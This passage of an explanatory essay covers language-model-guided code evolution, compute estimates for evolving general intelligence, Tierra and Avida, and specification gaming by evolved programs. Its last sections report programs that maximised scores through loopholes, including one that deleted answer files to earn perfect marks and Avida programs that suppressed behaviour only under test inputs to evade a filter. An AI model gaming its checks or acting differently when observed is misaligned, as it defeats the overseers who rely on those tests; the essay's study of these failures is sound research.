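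Other systems are designed to avoid this limit or choose parents better. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, so an agent that scores poorly but produces good offspring would be worth keeping.

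### How much does evolution contribute?

A language model can write good programs without any evolution, so these systems might succeed mainly because they ask a strong model many times and keep the best answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how much repetition alone helps. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with a single attempt at each, and 56% at least once in 250 independent attempts.

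Even 250 attempts per problem left 44% of the problems unsolved. Those problems must have been much harder for that model, because if every problem had a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 250 attempts would solve practically all of them. Evolution should help most on problems like these, if the model can make progress in steps and each step raises the score.

The developers' own tests suggest that building on earlier programs helps. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem when every prompt contained the same starting program. Removing background information from the prompts also worsened results on both tasks. On matrix multiplication, so did using only a small model or letting only one function evolve. Lange and colleagues found that always editing the starting circle-packing program gave the worst results, while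 always editing the current best program worked well at first and then stalled.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with stronger baselines. The first, random sampling, samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, then randomly picks a few that ran successfully and includes them in the prompts for the next batch. It uses scores only to choose the final program.

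They gave ShinkaEvolve and both baselines $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with models from the same family and the same prompts. These are some of the results:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
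| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have affected some of the results. Still, they show no sign of a consistent advantage from its extra components.

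How people set up the problem mattered more than the search. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover more functions and make it easier to optimize, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt states the best known result and suggests how to treat corners, edges and the center. ShinkaEvolve matched its published record in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plainer one. It therefore needed only 150 programs partly because of the hints in its prompt.

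Gideoni and colleagues found similar results on other tasks. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a specialized system called AIDE on six, but random sampling beat it on only two. Seeing earlier attempts evidently helped the model in those competitions, even without selection by score.

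Lange and colleagues reported that their evolved procedure beat majority voting on competition mathematics. Majority voting asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. When Gideoni and colleagues tested on a later year's questions, majority voting beat every procedure that an automated search had found. They attribute this to noisy scoring. They estimate that a procedure needs about 60 tries at each of the 30 questions to reduce the random error to half a percentage point. With the usual three tries, the error is about 2.2 points. The luckiest of 60 equally good candidates would then appear about five points better than it was, and the search would select it because of that luck.

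Gideoni and colleagues doubt that $20 is too little for the more elaborate systems to benefit from evolution. They point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment. There is some evidence that the design of the search matters. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open system, on six of nine problems at equal budgets. But this compares evolutionary systems only with each other, so it doesn't show that any of them beats a simple baseline.

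The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if we separate building on earlier programs from carefully selecting them. The developers' tests show that starting from the same program every time works poorly. Sequential sampling avoids this without selecting by score, and it performs about as well as a full evolutionary system. Model strength may also matter, because intermediate steps are less useful when a model can write a good program in one attempt.

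Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four evolutionary systems and five language models. On the mathematical problems, the median chain of edits from the starting program to the best one was only six steps long, so most of the programs did not lead to the best one. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during nearly every run, which suggests that the searches were partly repeating earlier work.

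Many of the later gains on mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimizer, using 24 evaluations for each program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score than most other edits, but the models made structural changes less often than they adjusted settings.

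Some results in 2026 came from people working with language models more directly. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* mentions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to settle a longstanding open problem about paths through a network. As models improve, an evolutionary search has to outperform both repeated sampling and this kind of collaboration.

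### Is it still genetic programming?

Novikov and colleagues place AlphaEvolve in the tradition of genetic programming. AlphaEvolve has a population of programs, a fitness test, selection, and children that inherit most of their code from a parent. They describe its mutation operator as the new part. People used to design such operators by hand, which was difficult, but now a language model uses its general knowledge to change the programs. Researchers have changed the operators before, as when Chellapilla dropped crossover, and people still considered the work genetic programming.

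The argument against naming the method after natural selection is that most of the improvement now comes from the language model's changes to the programs. A random mutation contains no information about the problem, so any progress has to come from selection. A language model contains a great deal of information about the problem before the search begins. It can also follow advice, and in the Nikodym experiment one sentence about what was possible changed the outcome. If sequential sampling does as well without selecting parents by score, the name is misleading.

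Language-model-guided evolution fits the usual definition of genetic programming, since it is an evolutionary search over programs. But Koza claimed that such a search could succeed with little knowledge of how to solve the problem. AlphaEvolve's successes don't support that claim, because its language model was trained on an enormous amount of human work on similar problems.

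## Whether simulated evolution could produce general intelligence

AlphaEvolve draws on human knowledge through its language model, but natural selection produced human beings without any such help. Some people therefore expect that a computer could evolve general intelligence from simple beginnings, given enough computing. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

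1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be able to match the search that evolution carried out.
4. So before long, people will be able to evolve general intelligence on computers.

They also discuss a looser version, in which engineers don't have to copy evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people later achieved it in their own way. On this version, a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem can't be too difficult, and engineers will probably solve it somehow.

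The looser version of the argument doesn't require an estimate of how much computation evolution used, but it assumes that engineers are good at finding intelligent designs. That assumption needs support from something other than evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers would expect them to succeed even at problems that are extremely hard for evolution, so the argument from evolution would add nothing.

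Everyone in this debate accepts that evolution produced human intelligence, but they disagree about how much computing it would take to repeat the process and whether intelligence evolved on Earth only through great luck.

### How much computing evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the size of evolution's search by counting the neurons a computer would have to simulate. They leave out the billions of years before nervous systems, because engineers already have computers and don't need to evolve cells.

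Insects account for most of the neurons. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), they would have 10^24 in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans add very little, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a realistic model of the neuron's electrical behavior takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could take up to 10,000 times as many as the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together could take as few as a thousandth as many as the simple one. The range is about 1 to 10^10 operations per neuron per second.

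To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than real time. The required speed, in operations per second, is

neurons × operations per neuron per second × speed-up.

This gives 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 at the low end and 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 at the high end.

Shulman and Bostrom print the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The high end is right, but their own inputs imply a low end of 10^34. The printed low end is probably a slip, because they also say that a century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough. The fastest computer at the time did 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, the fastest computer would reach about 10^31 after a century, which is enough for the printed figure but well short of 10^34.

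These figures are in operations per second, while estimates of the computing used to train AI systems are in total operations. Over a year, which has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the corrected range comes to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

Two other estimates are in the same region. In a 2020 forecast of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra also counted the work done by nervous systems and put evolution's total at about 10^41. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, instead counted operations on DNA, RNA and proteins and got 10^48 to 10^50. The table compares these estimates with the largest AI training run that had a published estimate in September 2025, which was about 5 × 10^26 operations. Training runs since then have probably used more.

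| Estimate of evolution's computing | Total operations | Multiple of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 3 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^11 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Mahoney | 10^48 to 10^50 | 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^23 |

Cotra's estimate agrees with the corrected low end but does not strongly confirm it, since both use similar reasoning. Mahoney counts a different kind of operation, and many of those operations had nothing to do with brains. Still, every estimate in the table is far out of reach. Even if the computation used in the largest training run quadrupled every year, it would take about 25 years to reach 3 × 10^41, and spending can't keep rising at that pace for that long.

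Evolution must have relied almost entirely on keeping partial successes, because even its enormous number of trials was far too small for blind guessing to produce the human genome. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Blind guessing with 10^40 tries could find a particular string of about 133 bits, but the useful part of the human genome contains hundreds of millions of bits. A simulation could repeat evolution's success only if its fitness landscape also had intermediate steps that selection could keep.

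### What might make it cheaper

An engineer simulating evolution could depart from nature's methods. Natural selection does not favor intelligence as such. A bigger brain needs more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of the selection on Earth acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A simulation could score intelligence directly, use gradually harder tests and avoid many of the useless mutations.

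Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings might amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. The corrected low estimate exceeds the compute used in the largest training run by about 15 orders of magnitude, so the project would still be impossible with a saving of 5 or 10, but with a saving of 25 it would need far less compute than that run.

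The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the creatures' environment. Natural evolution had a real environment, but a simulated one could take far more computation than the brains if it had to be accurate down to small details. Using robots in the real world would tie evolution to real time, so important steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think that much simpler worlds would probably be enough, and might work better if people designed them to favor abstract reasoning. This is plausible, since a creature could learn arithmetic, for example, without realistic weather. But nobody has evolved general intelligence in any simulated world, so we don't know how simple the world can be.

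Starting the search later, with something like the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees about six million years ago, would also reduce the computation. Even if the population were ten million and every brain were human-sized throughout, the search would require about 2 × 10^35 operations under the simple neuron model. That is over a billion times less than the same model's estimate for the whole history of nervous systems, but still around 400 million times the largest training run. Someone would also first have to build an artificial ape in a form that evolution could improve.

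Another possible saving comes from learning, because a genome only has to specify a creature that can learn what an adult knows. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012), an unreviewed paper, roughly estimates what it would take to evolve such a learner.

Let C be the number of bits needed to specify the learner, L the time it takes to learn what a person learns, and R the number of bits that must change together before there is any improvement. The search tries all 2^R combinations of the next R bits, keeps the best and repeats this C/R times. Because early versions have less to learn and take less time to test, the total is roughly

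½ × 2^R × (C/R) × L.

Raj sets C to 400 million bits, in line with estimates of the useful information in the human genome, R to 30 and L to 25 years. This gives about 1.7 × 10^17 years of simulated life. A billion learners living at the same time would need 170 million years. Simulating a human brain with the simple neuron model takes 10^14 operations per second, so the total is about 5 × 10^38 operations, or a trillion times the largest training run.

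R is the weakest part of this calculation. It measures the difficulty that made the TRAP and XOR problems so hard, where several parts had to be right before any of them counted. Nobody knows how often this happens on the way to general intelligence. Raj chose 30 so that a population of one billion could try every combination in a single generation, not because of any evidence about brains. If R were 20, the total would be nearly 700 times smaller, and if it were 40, almost 800 times larger.

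Raj concludes that only slow evolution can supply the starting structure that efficient learning requires, and that AI systems therefore could not rapidly create ever more powerful successors. This doesn't follow from the calculation, because engineers can write a learning algorithm themselves, as they did with the ones that train neural networks, instead of finding its bits by trial and error.

### Was Earth lucky?

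All these figures are for one planet on which evolution produced intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million similar planets, anyone repeating the process should expect to simulate about a million planets.

Intelligence could be very rare even though it evolved here. In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman explains why by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins evolved sonar, which is good evidence that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve, because if it were, we would not expect to find it on our planet. But we would find intelligence on our planet however hard it was to evolve, because planets without it have no observers.

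This is an *observation selection effect*. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two extremes. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, and in the other, only one in 10^1000 does. If the universe is large enough for intelligence to arise in both cases, all intelligent observers will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, so finding this doesn't tell them which case they are in.

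The history contains other clues, and one way to use them is the *self-sampling assumption*, the rule that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as members of evolved civilizations. Suppose sonar evolved either on 1% of planets with civilizations or on all of them, and we initially consider the two equally likely. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. We can reason the same way about anything in Earth's history that our existence did not require.

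The most useful example is intelligence in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without having learned to do so. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

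Our existence did not depend on any of these animals becoming intelligent, so evolving something like a crow's brain from a wormlike nervous system is probably not extremely hard, at least under Earth's conditions.

This evidence has several gaps. The common ancestor already had a nervous system, and getting that far may have taken extraordinary luck. The ancestor may also have had some hidden feature that made brains easy to extend. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies, for example, all use proteins and control genes inherited from a shared ancestor, even though they look like separate inventions. Or the hard part may have come last, between crows or apes and people. The lack of any other known species at our level is weak evidence of difficulty, since the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role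 that another toolmaker might have filled.

The timing of our evolution also gives clues about how easily intelligence evolves. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for roughly another billion, so we appeared about four-fifths of the way through the available period. The physicist Brandon Carter thought this suggested that intelligence is rare. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet's lifetime, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to that lifetime. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve, so most planets never produce it.

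The economist Robin Hanson developed this idea using locks. Suppose someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person will usually fail, but in the rare successes, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, often between a quarter and a third of an hour, so you can't tell from the times which one was the hardest. The time left over at the end also tends to be about as long.

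In evolution, a "hard step" is one that would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n of them within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. So among the planets that do succeed, the share that finish within the first four-fifths of the period is

(4/5)^n.

The chance of finishing with at least a fifth of the time to spare, as we did, is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven and about 1% with twenty, so there were probably not dozens of hard steps. Under the same model, probably at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

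If the hard steps were early ones, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, they matter little for AI, since a computer scientist can skip them. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. A single step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000 would still fit the timing.

People who adopt the *self-indication assumption* get a much more optimistic answer. Under this rule, your existence is a reason to favor theories on which there are many observers like you. Suppose a radio station tosses a coin to decide whether to phone one person or a hundred, chosen at random from the directory. If your phone rings, it's much more likely that the station called a hundred people, because you had a better chance of being called in that case. In the same way, many more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so your existence is strong evidence that it does.

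This reasoning favors common intelligence so heavily that biological evidence could hardly change the conclusion. In the example with one planet in 10^1000, it would outweigh evidence that made rare intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as common intelligence. It also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. These are good reasons to be wary of relying on it, although philosophers have not agreed on a better rule.

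Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not refute it. That seems right for the looser version of the argument, because the evidence from animals and timing makes it less likely that everything since the first brains depended on luck. The evidence gives much less support to the literal version, which would need an enormous reduction in computation even if Earth was typical.

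### What to select for

A simulation that scores intelligence directly needs a test of it, and a fixed test is easy to pass without intelligence. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions on many subjects. A program that only lists 1,000 answers can get a perfect score. It is also easy to evolve because each correct answer adds a point, as in the digit-by-digit test of the twenty-digit password. Starting from random answers and changing one at a time, a search that keeps only improvements needs about 6,800 tries. Any program capable of reasoning would be far harder to find.

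New questions for every generation would prevent memorization, but they would make the scores noisy. A program that gets 51% of such questions right is slightly better than one that guesses, but in a test of 1,000 questions the guesser will often score higher. To make the difference twice as large as the typical random error, each program would have to answer about 20,000 questions. With 1,000 programs, that is 20 million answers per generation to detect a small initial improvement.

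People won't be able to write enough questions, and if a computer program generates them, the evolved programs may rely on patterns in its output that help with these questions and nothing else. Many of the abilities that make people generally intelligent, such as learning a profession or carrying out a long project, also show up only over months or years, so each evaluation would have to simulate a large part of a life, as Raj's calculation assumes.

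A test also needs questions that weak programs can sometimes answer. Otherwise they all score the same, and selection can't favor any of them. The gradually harder tests that Shulman and Bostrom suggest would meet this need if their designers knew which simple abilities lead to general intelligence. But simple questions are also the easiest to answer with narrow tricks. These problems don't prove that a good test is impossible. People can often tell when a program is relying on a trick and change the test, but this adds human judgment to a process that was supposed to need very little of it.

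Nature had no test of intelligence, only survival and reproduction. Some researchers have tried to do without a test as well.

### Tierra

In 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra, a system in which computer programs compete to copy themselves. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how processor time plays the role of energy in this system and memory plays the role of space. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so selection happens without anyone scoring the programs.

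Ray designed the machine code so that a mutated program would have a better chance of still working. It had only 32 instructions, and a program found a place in the code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address. The programs ran on a simulated computer, partly so that they could not spread to real ones.

Ray wrote the first program himself. It had 80 instructions and only measured itself, copied itself and started the copy running. He put it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Copies soon filled the memory, and from then on the system deleted old programs to make room for new ones. The mutations came from occasional copying errors.

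Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions of running time. A single-bit mutation could produce one of them by changing the pattern that marked the start of the copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. The program then miscalculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only that much of itself. The offspring had no copying routine, but Tierra allowed programs to run code in their neighbors' memory, so it used a neighbor's.

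Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Later programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves. After these programs had wiped out the parasites, a shorter kind appeared that could reproduce only beside others like itself. Cheats followed that sat between two of these shorter programs and seized control as it passed from one to the other.

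Ray had designed none of these relationships. Tierra is strong evidence that competition alone can keep changing what counts as success, without anyone writing new tests. But every program in this history did the same job, getting itself copied. Shorter programs were quicker to copy, so selection often favored programs that did less. The cooperating programs had 61 instructions, 24% fewer than the one Ray wrote. Nothing in Tierra favored programs that could plan or reason.

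Ray had hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animal appeared in a short time. Tierra produced a lot of variety early on but eventually stopped producing anything new. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, researchers widely believe that the original kind of Tierra does not keep producing more complex programs.

*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* also points out that the observation selection effect applies to life on Earth but not to artificial life. We could not exist unless evolution on Earth had produced something complex, but our existence did not depend on what happened in Tierra. A failure in Tierra is therefore fair evidence about what evolution does in that kind of world. It is weaker evidence about evolution in general, because Tierra is a very small world, with an 80-instruction program in 60,000 slots of memory.

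### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida, a successor to Tierra, added rewards for useful computation. Chris Adami, a physicist, began building it at Caltech in the early 1990s after reading about Ray's work. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) reports that Avida attracted Microsoft, which was worried that its programs would become too large to write without a crippling number of errors and was interested in evolving them instead. Adami's team spent a year studying which programming languages evolve well, but Microsoft then turned to more applied research.

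*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment with Avida. The team wanted to know how evolution produces a feature that depends on many parts. Richard Lenski also started the long experiment with bacteria that inspired Langdon's very long runs.

Each population had 3,600 programs, which began as identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but do nothing else. A program received extra processor time if it performed any of nine logic functions on its inputs, with more time for harder functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which returns "false" when both inputs are true and "true" otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, arranged correctly among other instructions. The shortest version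 the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. The extra programs made no difference, because there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions. None of the 50 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate could be as high as 6%, but it is clearly far below 46%.

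The middle row is more encouraging, because EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded. No particular reward was essential, so someone designing a world to evolve something complex would need to reward some useful intermediate abilities but would not have to guess the exact path.

The paths to EQU were indirect. In the population the team studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, each with one or more mutations. Eighteen steps were harmful, so a search that accepts only improvements would have missed this path. The step just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Only two programs ever carried the harmful mutation without EQU, and they were the ancestors of the whole final population.

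The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also used for simpler functions. This is good evidence that evolution builds complex features by reusing parts that were already useful for something else.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had stacked the deck by rewarding simpler functions, and they reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their answer is good for biology, where the question is whether complex features can evolve when intermediate forms are useful. It doesn't help someone trying to evolve general intelligence, who has to supply a world in which the intermediate forms are useful. The simpler logic functions were obvious stepping stones to EQU, but nobody has a similar list that leads to general intelligence.

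The scale is also very different. A person can write EQU in 19 instructions, but fewer than half the populations evolved it in about 16,000 generations. Adami told O'Neill that these worlds are "extraordinarily simple compared with the real world".

Better engineering of such worlds has had mixed results. Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, tested changes to Avida's simulated processor, running 200 populations of each version in each of seven environments. Letting programs specify more precisely which data an instruction should use helped in most environments, as did separating input from output. Most of the other changes, including extra memory and new kinds of jump, had no consistent effect, and some did harm. So a poor programming language can slow evolution, but improving the language does not by itself lead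 to much greater complexity.

### Evolution that does not level off

The literal argument from evolution assumes that a simulation with as much computing as nature used would be enough to match nature's results. That holds only if the simulated world keeps producing new things, rather than more of the same, as it gets more computing.

In the late 1990s Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed measuring open-ended evolution with statistics based on how many new components, such as genes or species, appear and then last longer than chance would explain. By these statistics, the fossil record showed what they called unbounded evolutionary activity, but no artificial system they knew of did.

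Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, responded by building a series of toy models, the last of which passed. The models were so unimpressive that Maley took this as a sign that the statistics missed something important. This is a case of a human exploiting a specification, and it shows how hard it is to define progress in a world without a goal. A world could pass a test that only counts lasting novelties by producing an endless supply of trivial ones.

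Researchers still use statistics of this kind, and recent work has extended the older experiments. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google reported that programs able to copy themselves can arise among random programs that run together and overwrite each other's code. Ray had to write the self-copying program that started Tierra by hand. The new result makes the start of evolution look easier, at least in a suitable programming language, but it only gets as far as Tierra's starting point.

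The Darwin Gödel Machine also belongs to this line of work. The weaker agents in its archive can lead to better ones, much as harmful mutations in Avida sometimes led to EQU. But it scores agents on fixed sets of programming problems, so once an agent solves them all, the score can't guide further improvement.

None of these systems has come close to producing general intelligence from simple beginnings. They were far smaller than the biosphere, so their failure doesn't prove that a much larger world would fail. But greater size alone is unlikely to be enough, since several of them stopped producing anything new long before they ran out of computing power.

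### How people built general systems instead

The most general AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by gradient descent rather than by simulated evolution. Their developers trained them mostly on text and other material made by people, then improved them using human judgments and tasks with checkable answers.

Gradient descent gets much more information out of each trial than evolution does. After running a neural network on an example, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. For a network with a billion weights, this takes roughly three times as much computing as running the network alone. Changing the weights one at a time and testing each change would take a billion runs. An evolutionary search normally gets only a score from each run, with no indication of which part of the program was responsible. But gradient descent needs the error to vary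 smoothly as the program is adjusted, so it can't be applied directly to most ordinary programs.

The training data are at least as important. A network that learns from human writing doesn't have to discover arithmetic, grammar or programming. Natural selection and thousands of years of human culture made that writing possible, and that computation doesn't have to be repeated. Engineers who train a network with 5 × 10^26 operations avoid most of evolution's search by starting from its results, so the training run doesn't show that they can do the same search with 10^15 times fewer operations.

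The looser argument has therefore held up much better than the literal one. Engineers have made much progress towards general intelligence by their own methods, as Moravec expected. That progress is more direct evidence about AI than anything in the fossil record, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence was hard to evolve, because a method that learns from people would work just as well if people had evolved only through extraordinary luck.

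Evolution still has a part in building these systems, for example when AlphaEvolve speeds up the code that trains them or evolution strategies tune a finished model. It could have a larger part if it found a better learning algorithm and left the model to learn its knowledge in training, as AutoML-Zero did on a small scale. But testing a learning algorithm means training a model with it. Testing a thousand candidates at full size would take as much computation as a thousand of the largest training runs, so researchers have to use much smaller models. The algorithm that works best on those may not work best at full size.

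## How evolved programs and creatures have behaved

Nobody has evolved a generally intelligent program, so we have no direct evidence about how one would behave. But researchers have evolved many simpler programs, simulated animals and robots, and some of their experiments show how behavior depends on how people set up selection. Small neural networks, rather than programs, controlled most of the robots below, and the game-playing strategies were fixed-length strings, but selection by score works in much the same way on all of them.

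### High scores without the intended result

The best-known examples are cases of specification exploitation. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. These are five of the exploits they describe:

| Goal | Score | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
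| Creatures that jump | Greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground | Heavy blocks on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air |
| Repair of a faulty sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Networks that learn which objects are food and which are poison | Rewards for eating food and punishments for eating poison | Networks that ignored the objects and ate every other one |
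| A controller that brakes aircraft landing on a ship | Low force on the aircraft, cable and pilot | A controller that produced a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero |

The falling creatures come from Karl Sims, who evolved the bodies and neural networks of simulated animals together in 1994. When a tower falls over without sliding, its midpoint moves sideways by half the tower's height. A creature 20 meters tall would therefore average a meter per second over the ten seconds just by falling, if its speed were measured at its midpoint. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

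Changing a score to close one loophole can open another. When Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures, he first scored each one by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then switched to the score in the table, and some very tall creatures seemed to jump almost ten times as high as before. He discovered the trick with the pole only when he watched them.

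The sorting program came from GenProg, the bug-fixing system. It passed the test by returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all the competing programs.

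The networks that seemed to recognize food had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could be right every time by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

The aircraft controller is the most worrying of the five, because it would have been dangerous outside the simulation. Robert Feldt, who ran the experiment in 1997, became suspicious when nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately. They were applying a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero and the worst possible landing received a perfect score.

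In most of these cases, the loophole was easier to evolve than the intended behavior. A tall body needs only a few large blocks, whereas walking needs limbs and well-timed movements.

The same process can also find good solutions that people would have dismissed. One team searched for the fastest gait a six-legged robot could use for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought walking without any foot touching the ground was impossible, but a simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution. Researchers can't tell a clever solution from an exploit by the score alone, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted.

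### Programs that behaved differently in a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, found an exploit that was harder to fix. He was studying how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and wanted to separate this from the benefit of performing tasks, which let a program copy itself faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent, so copying speeds should have stopped rising.

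The programs' copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose despite the test. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they seemed not to reproduce at all, then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

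The programs didn't need to understand that they were being tested. The test removed the improvements it could detect, which left only undetected ones to spread. Suppose 1,000 different mutations would speed up copying in the main environment, and just one of them happens not to speed it up with the test inputs. The system deletes the other 999 mutants and keeps that one, and its descendants spread because they copy themselves faster.

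Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did in the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Only a new mutation triggered a test, so exact copies of a program that passed could benefit from the task without being tested again. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

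### How common are these exploits?

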